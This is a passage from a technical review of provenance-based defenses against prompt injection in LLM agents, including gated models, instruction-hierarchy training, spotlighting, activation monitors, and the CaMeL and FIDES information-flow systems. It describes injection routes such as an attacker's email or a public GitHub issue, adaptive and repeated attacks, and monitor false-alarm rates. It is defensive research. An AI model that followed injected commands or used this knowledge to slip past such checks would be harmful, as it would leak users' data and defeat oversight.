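The gates were more effective with less than a thousandth as many trained parameters, so added capacity can't explain the gain here. This somewhat weakens the capacity explanation for AIR, but it doesn't confirm that the marker fades across layers. The gates may work better because they can cut off attention to untrusted text, which a tag or an added vector can do only indirectly, or because they are present at every layer. The main comparison doesn't separate these two explanations, but training gates in only the early or only the late layers would help separate them.

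The low rates may also overstate the protection. An attacker trained against the gated gpt-oss-20b rarely succeeded, so it had little to learn from and ended up weaker than one trained against SecAlign. An attack with access to the model's weights still reached a 50 percent success rate against the gates, although it needed about three times as much computation as against SecAlign or the undefended model.

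Shilov and colleagues also tested ASIDE on gpt-oss-20b, a larger model than any in the original study. The retrained model completed only 10 percent of ordinary tasks on the agent benchmark AgentDojo and almost none on three others, because it rarely produced usable tool calls. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it matched the original model when the prompt contained only the question, but fell from 82.3 to 74.1 percent when the prompt began with five worked examples. The rotation can't have caused that drop, since those prompts contained only trusted text, which ASIDE doesn't rotate. Shilov and colleagues suspect that retraining the whole model on short, single-turn examples damaged its ability to handle other formats. The failed tool calls might have the same cause, but agent prompts also contain rotated tool output, so the rotation could also have contributed.

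## What the evidence implies for defenses based on provenance

A defense based on provenance must ensure that the source of each piece of text affects what the agent does. If the model makes the decision, information from the source marker must reach the layers that shape that decision and outweigh wording that suggests a different source. Some developers have moved part of the decision from the model to ordinary software that checks source labels before the agent acts.

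### Defenses that depend on the model

**Training on role tags.** The instruction hierarchy, which Ye and colleagues trace to Wallace and colleagues (2024), led to a family of training methods that, according to Kariyappa and Suh, follow the same basic steps. Developers rank the sources and write training examples in which lower-ranked text contains a conflicting instruction. They then give the model a signal for each token's rank and train it to follow the higher-ranked text. StruQ and SecAlign both use special delimiters as the signal, but StruQ uses supervised training and SecAlign uses preference training. Meta SecAlign applies SecAlign's approach to larger Llama models.

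These methods work as intended only if the model reads the delimiter and gives it priority over wording. But a model can do well in training by relying instead on shortcuts such as the type of task or the position of the text, as Wang and colleagues found with Llama-3-8B. OpenAI later trained GPT-5-Mini on IH-Challenge, which used more varied conflicts. With a safety policy in the system message, the model's rate of unsafe behavior fell from 6.6 percent to 0.7 percent after this training, according to Guo and colleagues. However, adding more attacks to the training data made agents easier to hijack in research reported by Zorz (2026) in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. Zorz also warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times over.

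Spotlighting marks the source of a text throughout the text itself. For example, the software might put an unusual character between the words of an email, or convert the email to a simple code, and tell the model that text in this form is only data. Every word then has a mark close by, so the signal shouldn't fade in a long message as a tag's might. The software can choose a new character for each prompt, which makes the mark hard to imitate. But the model still has to understand what the mark means and act on it. In the separation tests described earlier, written labels and an explicit rule helped GPT-4 far more than Zephyr.

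Outside text can't forge the labels that ISE, ASIDE and AIR add to a model's vectors, but the model has to learn what they mean. The conflicting results for ISE suggest that this learning depends heavily on the training setup. No leading developer appears to have disclosed whether its deployed models receive these per-token labels in addition to role tags.

A monitor that reads internal vectors can stop an attack even if the model registers the injected command and follows it anyway. But it has to stay accurate on new attacks and new sources, where several of the probes described earlier lost accuracy. Even an accurate monitor raises many false alarms when attacks are rare. At the error rates reported for PIShield, if one text in 10,000 contained an injection, a million texts would produce about 99 correct alarms and 5,000 false ones.

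### Keeping provenance outside the model

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, splits the agent's work between two models. A privileged model writes a plan from the user's request, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call tools (*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, 2025). An interpreter, which is ordinary software, tracks where each value came from and checks a security policy before every tool call. The privileged model never sees tool output (*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, 2026), so a command in an email can't reach the model that chooses the actions.

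*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a related system built at Microsoft. Its planner works step by step and can see trusted results. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who may read both may read the result.

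Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to handle his unanswered mail. Priya has sent him sales figures, and Marco has asked about them but isn't authorized to see them yet. After the agent has read both emails, any reply it writes has the readers

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the agent can't send it to Marco without approval.

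FIDES can enforce two main policies. The first allows a consequential tool call, such as a bank transfer, only if it is based on trusted data. The second lets data go only to people who are allowed to read it. The first policy would block most useful work in an ordinary agent, because once the agent has read an outside email, it makes every later choice from a context that includes untrusted text. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables. The planner receives only a variable's name, but it can pass the variable to another tool.

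### An email task in FIDES

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the top three emails in an inbox and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. One of the emails contains an attacker's command to send mail to an outside address. Costa and colleagues describe how FIDES handles a task like this:

1. The planner, which has seen only trusted text, calls the mail tool. FIDES stores the emails in a variable called #read_emails_0 and shows the planner that name.
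2. The planner asks a quarantined model to summarize the contents of the variable. This model reads the attacker's command but has no tools to carry it out. FIDES stores the summary in another variable, #query_llm_0, and labels it untrusted.
3. The planner calls the Slack tool with the colleague's name and #query_llm_0.
4. The policy engine checks that the planner chose the tool and the recipient in a trusted context. The policy allows untrusted text in the body of the message, so the call runs.

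| Decision | What determines it | Can the attacker's email change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools to call | The planner's reading of the user's request | No |
| Who receives the summary | The planner's reading of the user's request | No |
| Whether the call may run | The labels and the policy | No |
| What the summary contains | The quarantined model's reading of the emails | Yes |

The planner here never reads the attacker's words, so it would be safe from the attacker's command even if it couldn't tell a user tag from a tool tag. The quarantined model does read them, and it may write an empty or false summary if it mistakes the command for part of its own instructions. The summary's content therefore still depends on how well that model distinguishes roles.

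Some plans depend on what the emails contain. If the user wants a calendar event whenever an email contains a meeting request, the planner needs to know whether there is one. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no and show the planner only that answer. A further query extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. The emails can then influence the plan by at most one bit. A choice among three tasks would allow log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, while free text has no such limit and could contain a whole command. An attacker could still get a false meeting into the calendar, but so could anyone who can send an ordinary meeting request.

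### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks. By their count, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with policy checks. Without the checks, 21 succeeded, because nothing stopped the planner from opening an untrusted variable and continuing the task. A simpler defense, which removes unneeded tools at the start of a task, let 20 through. The table shows the percentage of user tasks completed when there was no attack.

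| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Costa and colleagues emphasize that FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policy checks. But its completion rate was 34 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent's. It lost about 24 of those points before any policy was applied, partly because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary tool calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks, up from 41 percent with GPT-4o. Both models are old, and a current one would probably lose much less to such confusion.

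A better model can't complete tasks that FIDES's policy forbids. In many of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment the user wanted. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo injections while completing a comparable share of tasks.

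Microsoft has begun to build these checks into its products. Its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES had been added to Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for developers. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, has experimental support that covers only some tools. The checks should prevent an attack in which a public GitHub issue asks for information from a private repository. Once an agent has read both the issue and the repository, its context is labeled untrusted and private, and the policy doesn't let it post to a public page. The software can also ask a person to approve a blocked call, but Costa and colleagues warn that people who get many such requests tire of checking them.

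### Cases that source labels don't cover

**Misleading content.** The count of zero successful injections depends on what counts as success. AgentDojo's automatic scoring registered three against FIDES with policy checks, but Costa and colleagues excluded them after inspection. They excluded such cases when the software had blocked the call, the policy allowed the action, or the attack had changed only some text. A user who receives a false summary might disagree with the last reason. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* calls this a data-flow injection, in which the agent does the right task with the attacker's material, unlike a control-flow injection, which gives it a different task. A stricter policy could also require the body of a message to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't send anyone a summary of outside mail.

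In the blocked banking tasks, the file comes from an untrusted source, but the task requires following its instructions. A rule based only on provenance can't distinguish this file from an attacker's email. It can block both or ask the user each time.

Hiding untrusted data can lead a planner to act on partial information. In another banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the subject line of an untrusted transaction in a variable. The planner saw a large amount, decided that the transaction was suspicious, and changed the password without opening the variable. This broke no policy, and AgentDojo counted the task as completed, but a careful person would have checked the subject line first.

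Defenses based on provenance can label text incorrectly. FIDES treats everything in the user's message as trusted, including an article that the user has pasted in. In the AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues labeled a field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a real system has no list of the fields that attacks will use. Microsoft's labels for GitHub treat the contents of private repositories as trusted, so malicious text that a colleague copies into one would be labeled trusted.

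FIDES restricts where data goes, but the agent's choice of actions can also reveal information. For example, someone who sees the agent create a calendar event can infer that an email asked for a meeting. CaMeL has a related difficulty because its interpreter runs a language based on Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that Python's exceptions and mutable data types make it hard to give strong guarantees about information flow.

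### Injection resistance in current models

Deployed models that rely on training and added safeguards now resist most attacks in their developers' tests. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of direct injections and 97.13 percent of indirect ones, which arrive through emails and web pages. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reported in August that GPT-5.6 had a similar weakness to indirect injections.

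A single model's results can vary widely with the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat compared figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. On IH-Benchmark, the same model upheld the user's instructions in every tool conflict.

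If each attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 12 attempts about 90 percent of the time (1 − 0.822¹² ≈ 0.90). The observed rate rose more slowly, which suggests that attacks almost always failed in some test scenarios and succeeded within a few attempts in others, a difference that the average for one attempt doesn't show.

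Judgments of newer models conflict. In its system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes from the same card that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. Both can be right if they refer to different tests. Anthropic says the model's scores for coding and computer use fall between those of two earlier models. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6, especially against injections.

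PromptArmor, an outside tester, still found successful attacks on leading models from every provider in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long office tasks such as analyzing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor is a security vendor with a commercial interest in the problem, but its tasks are closer to ordinary business use than a short prompt with one injected sentence. None of these figures separates the effect of role markers from the effects of learned attack patterns or added filters.

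### Training alone or outside enforcement

The case for training alone rests mainly on flexibility. A trained model can read an entire email, follow its instructions when the user wants that, and ignore them otherwise, without anyone writing a policy for each tool. The low failure rates of GPT-6 Sol and the 200 failed attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding environment show that this approach can be very effective. If the worst likely outcome of an attack is a bad summary, an agent that completes half of its tasks is a poor substitute for a trained model.

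However, an attacker who can send one email can usually send another. If each attempt had an independent 2.87 percent chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 95 percent of the time. The Opus figures show that real attempts aren't independent, but also that repeated attempts raise the chance of success. Adaptive attackers have defeated many published defenses that looked strong in their original tests. A policy check in ordinary software doesn't depend on the wording of the attack, so rephrasing the attack doesn't help it get past the check. This is the best argument for outside enforcement, and the results for FIDES support it within the limits of its labels and policies. Pant and colleagues also exclude outside policy engines from their inseparability theorem.

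Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to buffer overflow attacks on conventional computers. Programs and data share memory on these machines, so attackers could supply data that the machine would run as a program. Safer programming helped, and so did hardware that blocks the machine from running anything in memory marked as data. The comparison supports enforcement outside the component under attack. It is less helpful for delegated instructions, because a processor seldom needs to run incoming data, while users often want an agent to follow instructions in a document.

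The evidence favors enforcement outside the model for actions that are hard to undo and already specified in the user's request, such as a payment to a named person. Developers still have to rely on training to protect the content of summaries, handle delegated instructions, and catch mislabeled text. A developer who adopts FIDES or CaMeL therefore has reason to care whether the quarantined model can tell its instructions from the text it is processing.

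### Tests for a claimed provenance defense

The failures found so far suggest what a developer should test before claiming that a defense works because it tracks the source of text:

1. Put the same command in a user message and in a tool message, at matched positions. The agent should treat it as an instruction only in the user message. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, describes a method for varying one factor at a time, based on a study of 14 models.
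2. Move typical attack sentences into the system message. A model that resists them equally there has probably learned their wording.
3. Vary tag and style independently, so that some tool output sounds like the user and some user requests sound like tool output.
4. Inject harmless but unusual commands. Ye and colleagues distinguish perceiving a role from memorizing attacks, and a request to answer in rhyme is unlikely to match a memorized attack.
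5. Change only the marker and keep every word, as Zverev and colleagues did when they left injected commands unrotated. If behavior stays the same, the marker isn't responsible for the protection.
6. Lengthen the messages and move the main instruction away from the start of the prompt.
7. Use tools, sources and attacks that played no part in training the model or fitting the monitor.
8. Let attackers adapt to the defense and try repeatedly, and report success by setting and number of attempts.
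9. Measure ordinary tasks against an unprotected agent, including tasks in which the user wants the agent to follow a document's instructions. Count how often the system asks for approval.
10. Give some text the wrong label, and include attacks that change only the content of a summary. These tests matter most for systems like FIDES, whose guarantees assume correct labels and don't cover the truth of what the agent reads.
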